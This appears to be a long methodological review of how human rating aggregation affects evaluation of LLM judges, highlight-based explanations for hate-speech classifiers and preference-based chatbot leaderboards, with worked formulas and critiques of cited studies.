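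The experiments measure a judge by what happens when people use it. One use is content filtering, where the judge decides which outputs to allow. Let $d_i^H$ be 1 if the share of people who accept "toxic" for item $i$ reaches the cut-off $\tau$, and 0 otherwise, and let $d_i^J$ be the same for the judge. Decision consistency is the share of items on which the two decisions match:

$$C=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[d_i^J=d_i^H].$$

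The other use is prevalence estimation, where the judge measures how many of a system's outputs have some property. The prevalence bias is the difference between the judge's estimate and the human one:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i^J-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i d_i^H.$$

A judge can do well on bias and badly on consistency, because opposite errors cancel out in an average. If it wrongly filters 50 of 1,000 replies and wrongly allows another 50, its bias is zero but its consistency is 90%. A judge with high consistency can't have a large bias, since the size of the bias is never more than $1-C$, where $C$ is the consistency.

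Prevalence estimates can also depend on how evaluators question raters. Suppose raters all find 50 of 1,000 replies clearly toxic and 850 clearly fine, but divide over the other 100 as they did over the reply above. At a 50% cut-off, the chatbot's toxicity rate is 5% with forced choice and 15% with response sets. A red-teaming study, in which testers try to provoke harmful outputs, could therefore report very different attack success rates for the same replies.

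### The eleven rating tasks

Guerdan and colleagues' first version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), tested five models on toxicity alone. In that test, the judge chosen by common validation methods performed 34% worse than the one chosen by their method. The final version covers 11 tasks and nine commercial models, and its largest gap is 31%. Both figures describe bad cases, so an evaluator shouldn't expect a gap that large every time.

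The tasks include rating the toxicity of online comments in the Civil Comments dataset and the three inference tasks in ChaosNLI. The others are rating news summaries (for relevance, coherence, factual consistency and fluency), judging whether an article supports a sentence, and rating two qualities of conversational replies. Outside Civil Comments and ChaosNLI, items had only three human ratings each, except those from the main summary dataset, which had eight. Guerdan and colleagues used 200 items per task and ran each judge ten times per item, with separate prompts for forced choice and response sets.

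The judges differed greatly in how they broke ties. A judge's $\beta$ is the probability that, when it picks the negative answer under forced choice, it would include the positive answer in its response set. On the fluency of summaries, estimates of $\beta$ ranged from 0.1 to 0.53 across judges. The estimates also varied from task to task, so an evaluator can't measure $\beta$ once for a model and use that value for every task.

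Civil Comments was a severe test because the researchers deliberately sampled comments with low agreement among raters. The test also combined "no" and "unsure" into one answer, so some raters counted as saying a comment wasn't toxic may have been unsure. But across the tasks, forced choice often ranked one judge above another that performed better in use. In an example from the guide published with the code for *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, OpenAI's o3-mini was the best judge but ranked fourth under forced choice.

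The ranking also reversed on summary fluency, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the smallest prevalence bias but one soft-label measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo first. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

For that comparison, the researchers assumed that people never saw a second reasonable answer. The mismatch came from the judges, which answered differently when asked for one option and when asked for all reasonable options. The researchers used the judges' forced choices to test agreement but their response sets to calculate prevalence. Using the forced-choice prompt for both would have avoided this source of error. Evaluators should test a judge with the prompt they will use in practice, whether or not they favour response sets.

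The eight judges in the August 2025 text, which also include GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, are now old, so their ranking is a poor guide to which model to use today. The method still applies, and measuring how a new judge breaks ties is fairly easy, because the evaluator only has to run both prompts.

### The human response sets were simulated

The main weakness of the study is that nobody asked people for their response sets. The datasets contained only forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues constructed human response sets under a range of assumptions. They used the same $\beta$ as for the judges. If a share $h$ of people picked "toxic", the share who would accept it is

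$$h+\beta(1-h).$$

In our example, 70% of raters picked "not toxic", and 30 of those 70 percentage points came from raters who saw both answers as right, so $\beta=0.3/0.7\approx 0.43$. With this value, the formula recovers the 60% who accept "toxic".

The researchers didn't know the true value for people, so they tried values across the range they had estimated for the judges. This is a sensible way to see how much the assumption matters, but there is no reason to think people fall within the same range as language models.

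They also kept $\beta$ the same for every item in a task, which is a stronger assumption than it may seem. On a task with two answers, the share who accept "toxic" then depends only on the share who picked it. It reaches the cut-off $\tau$ exactly when

$$h\geq\frac{\tau-\beta}{1-\beta}.$$

With a 50% cut-off and $\beta=0.3$, an item counts as toxic if at least 29% of people picked "toxic". So the simulated human decisions are the same as forced-choice decisions with the cut-off lowered from 50% to 29%. If $\beta$ is 0.5 or more, every item counts as toxic, even if nobody picked "toxic".

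Real response sets would be more informative than simulated ones. Two comments could each get 30% "toxic" votes, one because many people saw both answers as right and the other because people firmly disagreed. The simulation must treat these comments alike, although telling them apart is much of the reason to collect response sets.

The model also assumes that all raters break ties the same way. But when in doubt, raters from a group that a comment insults might pick "toxic", while others might pick "not toxic". This could explain some of the differences between rater groups in the DICES safety conversations. Forced choices alone can't show whether the groups interpreted a reply differently or only broke ties differently.

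A smaller problem is that the appendix tables put people who picked "not toxic" but would also accept "toxic" in the set containing only "toxic", rather than the set containing both. This doesn't change the share who accept "toxic", which determines the filtering decisions. But if the code follows the tables, it understates the share who accept "not toxic", which is used to calculate the response-set score.

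We have some evidence that people accept more than one answer, since annotators in Weber-Genzel and colleagues' inference experiment sometimes accepted several labels for the same item. But they were judging colleagues' arguments, which is different from marking every reasonable answer without help. We also can't use the experiment to get a value of $\beta$ for toxicity or fluency.

### When a simpler measure is good enough

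The response-set score in the experiments is a mean squared error, calculated from the share of raters who accept each answer rather than the share who pick it. In the example above, the error summed over both answers is 0 for Judge P and $(0.6-0.3)^2=0.09$ for Judge Q. Selecting judges by this score gave better results than selecting them by any other measure, at every value of $\beta$ that Guerdan and colleagues tried.

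It had a considerable advantage, though, because the calculation used the same $\beta$ that generated the simulated human decisions. A more realistic version estimated $\beta$ from a small sample (100 pairs in the main text, 200 in the appendix) in which each rating had both a forced choice and a response set. This did almost as well, but these pairs also came from the simulation. Real raters who answered the same question in both formats might remember their first answer or try to be consistent with it.

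Forced-choice measures didn't always pick the wrong judge. On SNLI, Cohen's kappa and prevalence bias favoured the same judge. In simulations with 50 artificial judges, all the measures performed similarly if the task was fully specified, or if people and judges tended to break ties in the same direction. The forced-choice measures, which use a single answer per item, did badly when people and judges broke ties in opposite directions. An evaluator with good reason to think a judge and the raters break ties in the same direction can therefore worry less about forced choice.

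Soft labels clearly outperformed hard ones. The best soft-label measure did nearly as well as the response-set score until $\beta$, the share of people picking the negative answer who would also accept the positive one, reached about 0.2 to 0.3. Soft labels may therefore be good enough when $\beta$ is below about 0.2.

It is less clear which soft-label measure to use. The main text recommends the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the human distribution $h$ to the judge's distribution $j$,

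$$KL(h\,\|\,j)=\sum_k h(k)\log\frac{h(k)}{j(k)}.$$

This measure ranks judges in the same order as cross-entropy against the soft labels, the main metric in the 2023 shared task, because the two differ only by a term that doesn't depend on the judge. Swapping $h$ and $j$ gives a different measure, which the main text advises against using. But according to a figure caption in the appendix, the swapped version performs well and the recommended one poorly. The guide to the code instead recommends Jensen–Shannon divergence, which stays the same when $h$ and $j$ are swapped.

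The version in the main text also has a practical problem. If a judge gives some answer 5% of the time, ten runs have about a 60% chance of missing it. If people give that answer, the divergence is then infinite unless the evaluator adjusts the estimated probability of zero. Jensen–Shannon divergence is always finite, so it seems the safer choice for now.

In the simulations, careless ratings affected the ranking of judges less than tie-breaking did. According to the guide to the code, even response sets collected quickly can rank judges reliably. The mathematics supports a narrower claim, that the ranking is safe if human mistakes don't shift the answers towards the worse judge by enough to reverse the comparison. The simulated judges met this condition because their differences from people were random and unrelated to the human mistakes. Hurried raters might instead mark just one box, which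 would make a judge that rarely selects two reasonable answers look better than it is. Mistakes that mostly go one way also had a large effect on estimates of prevalence.

### Recommendations and current practice

Guerdan and colleagues make four recommendations. Evaluators should specify the task fully whenever they can, so that raters know what to do if several answers seem reasonable. Otherwise, they should collect response sets and use a score designed for them. Evaluators who already have forced-choice data should collect a small extra sample with both forced choices and response sets. If they can't collect more data, they should compare distributions rather than majority labels.

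Specifying the task fully seems the best place to start, because this advice depends least on the simulated response sets. In the artificial-judge experiments, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for choosing a judge as three on a task that left ties to the rater. Clearer definitions also greatly raised agreement among Nakamura and colleagues' coders on one task, which suggests that better instructions help real people too. Evaluators would still have to check that raters use "maybe" only when both answers are reasonable, and not when they are tired or don't understand the question.

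Response sets may be easy to collect for yes-or-no questions, where marking both boxes could take less thought than choosing one. They are harder to use with more options. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, far too many to estimate from eight raters, so the researchers reduced the summary ratings to two categories. Their framework doesn't cover continuous scores, such as a factuality rating from 1 to 100.

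Several recent studies still validate or train judges with single answers. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 480 responses from 0 to 3, and the author, an expert in econometrics, independently scored 50 of them. They agreed on 90%, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, and differed by one point on the other five. Each difference could be a mistake by the judge or the author, or a case where either score was reasonable. A response set from the author would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

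*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) recruited 19 students to rate responses to maths problems and calculated kappa over all pairs of human and model judgements. This avoids the distortions of a majority vote, and forcing raters to choose one answer is probably less of a problem in maths than in judging toxicity. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) collected new human ratings of toxicity and sentiment. It cites imperfect agreement between the raters as a source of uncertainty in its human reference, which weakens its findings about accuracy. Response sets could show how much of that uncertainty comes from raters who think more than one rating is reasonable.

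Training can also change how a judge breaks ties. *Distributional LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses KL divergence to train judges to match the distribution of human ratings. If those ratings are forced choices, the judge will learn people's tie-breaking habits along with their opinions. That would make forced-choice agreement a more reliable guide to the judge's quality, but only for raters who break ties like the people in the training data.

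## Highlighted-word explanations compared with human highlights

To show moderators why a post was flagged, some classifiers highlight the words that led to the label. Evaluators check these explanations by asking people to highlight the words that justify the label, then measuring the explanation's plausibility, which is how closely the model's highlights match the human ones.

People who agree on a label often highlight different words, partly because there are over eight million ways to highlight words in a 23-word post. Evaluators therefore usually combine people's highlights into one reference before scoring, using the same rules they use for labels.

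### How the metrics work

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, brought together seven datasets with human highlights, from film reviews to reports of medical trials, and proposed metrics that researchers still commonly use. The simplest is token F1. If $E$ is the set of words the model highlights and $R$ is the human reference, then

$$F_1=\frac{2|E\cap R|}{|E|+|R|}.$$

The score is high only if most of the words the model highlights are in the reference and it highlights most of the reference words.

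Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of words highlighted by both the model and the reference by the number highlighted by either, $|E\cap R|/|E\cup R|$. An IoU above 0.5 counts as a match, and IoU F1 is calculated from the matches. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) compares each unbroken run of highlighted words separately, while Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard (2023), in *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?*, compare all the highlighted words in a text at once. Suppose the reference highlights word 2 and words 4 to 6, and the model highlights words 1 to 6. Comparing all the words at once gives an IoU of 4/6, which is a match. Comparing them run by run gives an IoU of exactly 0.5 at best, so there is no match and IoU F1 is zero.

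The third metric, AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve), is for models that give every word an importance score. It is 1 if all the reference words rank above all the others. A random ranking's expected score is roughly the share of words that are in the reference, so a longer reference raises the score an explanation can get by chance.

### The same explanations under different references

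Suppose three annotators highlight words {1,2,3}, {2,3,4} and {2,4,5,6} of a six-word comment. One explainer (a method that produces highlights) marks {2,3}, and another marks all six words. Their token F1 depends on the reference as follows.

| Reference | Words in it | Marks {2,3} | Marks all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 2, 3, 4 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| Union | 1 to 6 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Intersection | 2 | 0.67 | 0.29 |
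| Each annotator separately, averaged | – | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Nearest single annotator | – | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Highlighting the whole comment explains nothing, yet it gets a perfect score under union and the highest score when we compare it with each annotator and average the results. Token F1 penalizes it little here because the annotators highlighted more than half of the words on average. It would score lower on the real posts in HateXplain, the hate speech dataset from Mathew and colleagues, where people highlighted about 5.5 words per post and posts averaged 23 words. At those proportions, highlighting everything would get a token F1 of about 0.38, which is similar to several of the models that Mathew and colleagues tested, which scored between 0.36 and 0.41.

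The three combined references no longer conflict if the explainer ranks words instead of selecting them, because the intersection is always part of the majority set, which is always part of the union. An explainer that ranks words by how many people marked them (word 2 first, then 3 and 4, then the rest) gets a perfect AUPRC under all three rules. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) uses a version of token F1 that takes as many of the model's top-ranked words as there are words in the reference, and the same explainer gets a perfect score on that too. Since the reference sets how many words the model highlights, this metric measures the quality of the ranking but not whether the model highlights too much.

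The most reasonable reference depends partly on what annotators were told to mark. DeYoung and colleagues distinguish highlights that are sufficient to justify a label from comprehensive highlights, which include all the evidence. In validation sets of film reviews, the original highlights covered about 7% of the text, but highlights from annotators who had to mark all the evidence covered 19%. If annotators stop once they have marked enough, an unmarked word may still be good evidence, and a union recovers some of what each person left out. A word that only one annotator marked is more doubtful when they all had to mark everything relevant. A union also includes everyone's mistakes and grows with the number of annotators, as it does for safety ratings.

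### Majorities of two

Majority vote is ambiguous for many highlighted texts because only two people highlighted them. In HateXplain, two or three people highlighted each hateful or offensive post, and they were not always the people who had labelled it. When two people highlight a post, a word that only one of them marks has exactly half the votes. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* keeps words with at least half the votes, so its majority reference for those posts is the union of both people's highlights.

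ERASER seems to have used the intersection of its annotators' highlights instead. For film reviews, it measures human agreement by comparing each of two annotators with their majority, and the annotators average 0.989 recall and 0.693 precision. We would expect this pattern if "majority" meant words that both had marked, since each annotator would then have marked every word in the reference. Two studies can therefore both report scores against a majority while one uses a union and the other an intersection.

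Mathew and colleagues avoided the cut-off when they trained their models. They averaged the annotators' highlights, so that a word marked by two people out of three gets 2/3. They then turned the averages $x_i$ into shares of attention with a softmax, in which each word's share is proportional to $e^{x_i/\tau}$. Lowering the temperature $\tau$ shifts attention to the words with the most votes, which moves the soft reference towards the intersection. In the six-word example, word 2 gets 25% of the attention at $\tau=1$ and 67% at $\tau=0.2$, while the three words with one vote together fall from 39% to 7%. Mathew and colleagues tuned the temperature on validation data, so part of the aggregation rule was a training setting.

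### Disagreeing Rationales

Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, made the broadest comparison of these choices so far. They used HateXplain and HateBRXplain, a set of 7,000 Instagram comments about Brazilian politicians that two experts labelled and highlighted. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlights was 0.49 on HateXplain and 0.62 on HateBRXplain. The average IoU between annotators was 0.35 on one dataset and 0.67 on the other. The paper gives the same dataset name for both figures, but the lower one is presumably for HateXplain. If so, the highlights of a typical pair of HateXplain annotators would not count as a match under the usual 0.5 threshold.

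They trained two kinds of classifier, both based on BERT or its Portuguese counterpart, BERTimbau. For both, the model's explanation is its attention, the weights that control how much each word contributes at a given point in the network. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first learns to predict which words people highlighted, with some of the highlights hidden, and then learns to classify posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) learns both tasks at once, with a penalty when the model's attention differs from the human highlights.

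Muscato and colleagues trained versions on majority highlights, union highlights, randomly chosen words and soft highlights. The table shows plausibility for the main versions. For soft highlights, it shows the version whose training loss gave the highest token F1.

| Model and training highlights | HateXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
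| MRP, majority | 0.141 | 0.504 | 0.745 | 0.447 | 0.552 | 0.607 |
| MRP, union | 0.495 | 0.534 | 0.239 | 0.356 | 0.479 | 0.502 |
| MRP, soft | 0.498 | 0.552 | 0.435 | 0.465 | 0.521 | 0.578 |
| SRA, majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| SRA, union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| SRA, random words | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| SRA, soft | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

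On HateXplain, the union-trained MRP model scores much higher than the majority-trained one on IoU F1 (0.495 against 0.141) but much lower on AUPRC (0.239 against 0.745). An AUPRC of 0.239 is about what a random ranking would get if people highlighted a quarter of the words. Across the ten configurations tested, the correlation between IoU F1 and AUPRC was 0.01, so a model's score on one metric was almost no help in predicting its score on the other.

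There was no such reversal on HateBRXplain. The union-trained versions of both models did worse on all three metrics, and the correlation between IoU F1 and AUPRC was 0.35. Muscato and colleagues conclude that soft and intermediate highlights (union or random) generally score better on the metrics than majority ones. The HateXplain results fit that conclusion reasonably well, but on HateBRXplain the SRA model trained on majority highlights had the best score on every plausibility metric.

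### What could have produced the reversal

Several things changed at once in the MRP comparison, so its result can't be read as the six-word example on real data. The models learned from different highlights, and the soft versions also learned from soft labels. IoU F1 needs a yes-or-no reference, whereas the paper's appendix describes AUPRC as using graded highlights. The paper also doesn't specify which reference was used to score each row. To isolate the aggregation rule, researchers would need to keep a trained model's highlights fixed and change only the reference.

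The baseline is another problem. The majority-trained MRP model's scores on HateXplain are identical to three decimal places to those in the paper that introduced SRA, on all three metrics. Muscato and colleagues therefore probably copied them instead of running the model again. If the two groups' code counts IoU matches differently, the gap between 0.141 and 0.495 could be partly or even mostly a difference in counting. The paper's definition of IoU F1 adds to the confusion. Its appendix gives the formula

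$$\frac{2\,\mathrm{IoU}}{1+\mathrm{IoU}}=\frac{2|E\cap R|}{|E|+|R|},$$

which is token F1 under another name. The reported scores for the two metrics are different, so the code must have calculated something else.

For the student project *Exploring Hate Speech Detection with HateXplain and BERT*, Mehra, Subramaniam and Kundu (2022) trained BERT on three versions of the human highlights: words that all annotators had marked, words that any annotator had marked, and averaged highlights. They reported large gains in plausibility over the published model, which had an AUPRC of 0.626. But their own model trained on averaged highlights, as in the original study, scored 0.868, higher than either of their new versions. The comparison with the published score was therefore misleading, because most of the apparent gain came from something other than the aggregation rule. The choice of training highlights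 also barely changed IoU F1, which was 0.139, 0.144 and 0.142 for the three versions.

Copied scores also affect the correlation of 0.01. Three of the ten HateXplain configurations have plausibility scores that match those in earlier publications, and without those three the correlation is about 0.33. Neither figure is precise, because with ten configurations even a true correlation of 0.6 could produce an observed value near zero.

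Muscato and colleagues used one random seed for each configuration, so we can't tell how much the results would vary with retraining. For the original SRA model, IoU F1 had a standard deviation of only 0.005 across five seeds, so the larger differences among the SRA models are unlikely to be due to luck. But something other than the aggregation rule must also matter, because the SRA model trained on random words had the highest IoU F1 on HateXplain. The HateBRXplain results may be another sign of this. The paper gives the majority cut-off as 0.5 without specifying whether a word at exactly 0.5 counts as highlighted. If it does, majority and union highlights would be identical with two annotators, and the rule could not explain SRA's drop from 0.716 to 0.321.

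The results may also not apply to current language models, which are far larger than BERT and can generate explanations in sentences. Few datasets would allow a broader test. *X-MuTeST* (2026) describes word-level highlights for hate speech as scarce even in English and adds new ones in English, Hindi and Telugu.

### Union and intersection as training material

Highlights can also help a classifier learn, so training with them might show which aggregation rule picks out the most useful words. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) compared union and intersection highlights on HateXplain using four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters. They concluded that including words on which annotators disagreed seemed to help.

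In one test, Kamp and colleagues trained models to predict which words people had highlighted, then divided each model's F1 by that of a baseline that gives every word the more common label. For BERT, the F1 was about 0.75 for union highlights and 0.90 for intersection highlights, and the ratios were 1.15 and 1.04. But because so few words are in the intersection, the baseline already scored 0.863 there, and no model could have reached a ratio above 1.16. A fairer measure, which the paper uses elsewhere, is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect score that a model closes. By that measure, the four models averaged about 31% for union highlights and 32% for intersection highlights.

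Another test checked whether training on highlights improved classification, and the improvement again looked larger for union highlights. The score of ModernBERT, a newer version of BERT, rose by a factor of 1.22 with the union, from 0.499 to about 0.61, and by a factor of 1.14 with the intersection, from 0.547 to about 0.62. The union's apparent advantage comes from its lower starting score, but the starting scores should have been equal, since the models were trained without highlights on the same posts and labels.

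Kamp and colleagues also found that a model's confidence changed less when they kept only the union highlights than when they kept only the intersection. This is partly because the union contains every word in the intersection and usually more, so the model receives more of the original post. Keeping the entire post would leave the model's confidence unchanged, but the entire post wouldn't be a good explanation.

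### Whose highlights do models match?

A combined reference can also hide differences between groups of annotators. Jakobsen and colleagues recruited people from six groups, defined by age (under 36 or over 37) and ethnicity (Black, Latino or White). They labelled and highlighted items from two sentiment datasets, DynaSent and SST-2, and a set of common-sense questions, CoS-E. One person from each group annotated each item. The researchers analysed highlights only for the 522 items that all six annotators had given the same label, so label disagreements could not explain the results.

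The researchers compared these highlights with explanations from 16 models. They used two methods to calculate how much each word mattered to a model, then selected as many of the top-ranked words as each group had highlighted on average. On the sentiment tasks, the models generally matched older annotators better than younger ones of the same ethnicity, except for young White annotators on SST-2. On the common-sense questions, agreement with the models differed little between groups.

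The differences between groups were fairly small. Token F1 averaged 0.29, and the gap between a model's best-matched and worst-matched groups averaged 0.054, though that is nearly a fifth of the average F1. Some gap between the highest and lowest of six scores would appear by chance even if the models matched every group equally well. Larger models were better at the tasks but usually matched people's highlights less well, and their gaps between groups were no smaller.

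Young Black annotators' highlights were the least similar to other groups' on the sentiment tasks. A majority reference would therefore probably drop more of their words than any other group's, even when everyone agreed on the label. The union would keep those words, but an explainer could miss most of them and still score well. Scoring against each group separately would show those misses directly.

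### Scoring against the nearest annotator

Combining highlights can produce a reference that matches no annotator's reasoning. One annotator might flag a post because of a slur and another because of a threat. The union of their highlights contains both reasons, and the intersection may be empty. An explanation that highlights only the threat is reasonable but would score poorly against either reference.

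An alternative is to compare the explanation with each annotator's highlights and keep the best score:

$$\max_j F_1(E,R_j).$$

ERASER's rule for IoU matches is broadly similar, because a model's highlight counts as a match if it overlaps enough with any human highlight. This supports a claim that at least one person would have given much the same explanation, but not the stronger claim that most people would accept it.

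Like the union rule, this approach is more lenient when there are more annotators. A model could also match the same group of annotators every time and never the others, so an evaluator should report which annotators were nearest.

A human baseline helps if people and models are scored against the same number of references. In the six-word example, we can score each annotator against the closer of the other two, which gives people an average of 0.63. Scored against the same pairs, the explainer that marks {2,3} gets 0.80 and the one that marks the whole comment gets 0.76. Since marking everything beats the human baseline, beating it doesn't show that an explanation is useful, and the evaluator also needs to check how much of the text the explanation highlights.

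### A plausible explanation can still be false

All these scores compare the model's displayed highlights with people's highlights, without using any information about how the model reached its verdict. Suppose two classifiers highlight the same insult, but one flagged the post because of the insult and the other because it mentions Muslims. They get the same plausibility score under every aggregation rule, although a moderator would want to know about the second classifier's bias. An accurate explanation of that classifier would highlight only "Muslims". It would probably match people's highlights badly, but it would be more useful to the moderator because it would reveal the bias.

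An explanation is faithful if it reflects what the model relied on. DeYoung and colleagues measure faithfulness with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's confidence after they remove the highlighted words, and a large drop suggests that the words mattered. Sufficiency is the drop after they keep only those words, and it should be small. Neither measure needs human highlights, so the choice between majority and union affects the scores only if the evaluator uses human highlights to decide how many words to remove.

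The explanations that best match human highlights are not always the most faithful to the model. On film reviews, DeYoung and colleagues compared a model's attention with LIME, which estimates each word's importance by changing the text and observing the prediction. Attention matched human highlights better (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280), but LIME scored higher on faithfulness (comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129). The pattern was the same for a model that Mathew and colleagues trained on human highlights. Its attention scored 0.841 on AUPRC and 0.281 on comprehensiveness, while LIME scored 0.685 and 0.343.

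Training a model to match human highlights makes a high plausibility score even less informative. The main version of SRA trains one of BERT's 144 attention heads (the components that calculate attention weights) so that its weights resemble people's highlights, then displays those weights as the explanation. The other heads can still give weight to different words. Compared with ordinary BERT, SRA raised token F1 from 0.497 to 0.651, but the faithfulness results were mixed. Comprehensiveness fell slightly, from 0.447 to 0.417, while sufficiency improved from 0.057 to −0.013.

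Human ratings of faithfulness cannot replace such tests. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate a model's highlights on 40 HateXplain posts, including whether the highlighted words had probably influenced the prediction. Agreement was low overall. On a post about girls joining the Boy Scouts, ratings ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5 for plausibility and from 2 to 4 for faithfulness. The raters saw only the post, the label and the highlights, so their faithfulness ratings would have been guesses even if they had all agreed.

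Tests that remove words often leave broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, as Kamp and colleagues point out, so a drop in confidence may partly reflect the odd text. An evaluator can compare the drop with the one from removing the same number of random words, as DeYoung and colleagues did. On film reviews, random removal gave a comprehensiveness of 0.058, less than half the figure for attention and less than a third of the figure for LIME.

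## Win rates and leaderboards built from human preferences

Many chatbot evaluations don't have reference labels. People see two models' replies to the same prompt and say which they prefer, and the evaluator combines their votes to rank the models. The rule for combining votes therefore affects the score directly, instead of through the reference labels.

### How votes become a ranking

A model's win rate is its average credit over the comparisons it appears in:

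$$W_a=\frac{1}{n_a}\sum_i c_{ai},$$

where $c_{ai}$ is 1 if model $a$ wins comparison $i$, 0 if it loses and usually 0.5 if it ties. Evaluators can rank models by this number. If some models have faced stronger opponents than others, they usually fit a Bradley–Terry model instead, which estimates each model's strength from its results against the others.

Before calculating win rates or rankings, evaluators must choose who votes, how to merge several votes on the same pair of replies, and how much a tie is worth. Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models, usually gets one vote per comparison, so there is nothing to merge. MT-Bench and MultiPref, two datasets of human preferences, have several votes on many comparisons, so researchers can test how much these choices change the results.

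### How much a tie is worth

Ties are common. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 30–40% of votes in three Chatbot Arena datasets were ties.

| | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties dropped | Win rate, ties worth half | Win rate, ties worth nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 45 | 15 | 40 | 75% | 65% | 45% |
| Model Y | 64 | 30 | 6 | 68% | 67% | 64% |

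X ranks higher if the evaluator drops ties, and Y ranks higher under the other two rules. X is the better choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid replies worse than the opponent's, and Y for someone who wants replies that are clearly better.

Chatbot Arena's developers counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes alternatives that treat a tie as a separate outcome and estimate its probability from the votes. But an evaluator who wants a single score per model still has to decide how much a tie counts.

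Counting a tie as half a win for each model makes most sense if a tie means that the models are about equally good. Tang and colleagues tested this by leaving ties out when they updated the models' ratings. This improved predictions of later votes, including ties, by 0.5% to 3% in relative terms, depending on the rating system. Ties were 37% more likely relative to other outcomes on the easiest prompts, but the difference between two models' ratings barely helped predict a tie. Ties may therefore depend more on the prompt than on whether the models are about equally good.

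*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) found the opposite pattern on Chatbot Arena. The median tie rate was 11.4% over all well-sampled pairs of models but 21.1% over closely matched pairs. The two studies may have counted ties differently. Arena voters can choose "tie" or "both are bad", and Tang and colleagues' draw rate of 30–40% suggests that they combined the two.

Lee also calculated how many judgements an evaluator needs to detect that people prefer one model. If a share $0.5+\delta$ of people prefer it, a standard test with a 5% false-positive rate needs about

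$$n\approx\frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

judgements for a 90% chance of detecting the preference. The next table uses the 10th-percentile margin, meaning that 90% of the model pairs had a larger $\delta$.

| Treatment of ties | Margin $\delta$ | Judgements needed, as published | Judgements needed, from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 0.133 | 186 | 149 |
| Half a vote for each model | 0.105 | 300 | 239 |
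| Counted against one model | 0.093 | 385 | 304 |

The published numbers don't match the formula, but the ratios between them do. Compared with dropping ties, counting each tie as half a vote seems to require about 60% more judgements, and the pessimistic count in the last row about twice as many.

Most of the 60% difference comes from leaving ties out of the 186 votes and overestimating the variance of half votes in the 300. If a share $t$ of votes are ties, counting them as half votes shrinks the margin from $\delta$ to $(1-t)\delta$. The drop from 0.133 to 0.105 corresponds to 21% ties, so an evaluator who wants 186 votes with a winner has to collect about 235 in total. Half votes also vary less than the formula assumes, because a tie always adds 0.5. Correcting for this reduces the 300 to about 237. Dropping ties and counting them as half votes therefore require almost the same amount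 of data when only two models are compared.

The pessimistic count, however, can make two equally good models look different. If 20% of votes are ties, it gives one model a win rate of 40% and the other 60%, and a large enough study would then detect a difference that doesn't exist.

Ties matter much more when evaluators report agreement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions on topics such as writing, maths and coding. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on six models' answers. Agreement on the first part of each question was as follows.

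| | Ties included | Ties excluded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Random answers | 33% | 50% |

The often-repeated claim that GPT-4 agrees with people over 80% of the time relies on excluding ties. But GPT-4 agrees with a person slightly more often than a second person does whether ties are included or excluded, so the rule hardly affects that comparison. The published counts imply that GPT-4 and a person picked opposite winners in about 10% of cases, compared with about 13% for two people. Most of the other disagreements were between a tie and a win, which disappear when ties are excluded.

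A judge that rarely calls a tie can pick the opposite winner from humans more often than one that calls more ties. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), GPT-4.1 called a tie on 4.25% of single-turn prompts and picked the reply humans had voted against 1,102 times. A method that compared which key facts the replies contained did so 817 times.

The meaning of "both are bad" has also changed over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Arena votes on models whose versions never changed. In fourteen pairs of models that voters saw often in both 2023 and 2024, the "both are bad" share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters also chose it more often over time, so new voters weren't the only cause. But in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of votes with a winner showed no trend.

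If "both are bad" counts as half a win, this rise pulls win rates towards 50%. Ignoring ordinary ties, the win rate of a model that wins 70% of the votes with a winner would fall from 66.9% to 65.3%, even though neither the models nor people's preferences between them had changed. Evaluators can avoid this by comparing models over the same period or by reporting "both are bad" separately.

### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

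The MultiPref dataset has 10,461 comparisons between six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) used the dataset to test whether model rankings depend on which of these two groups an evaluator hires.

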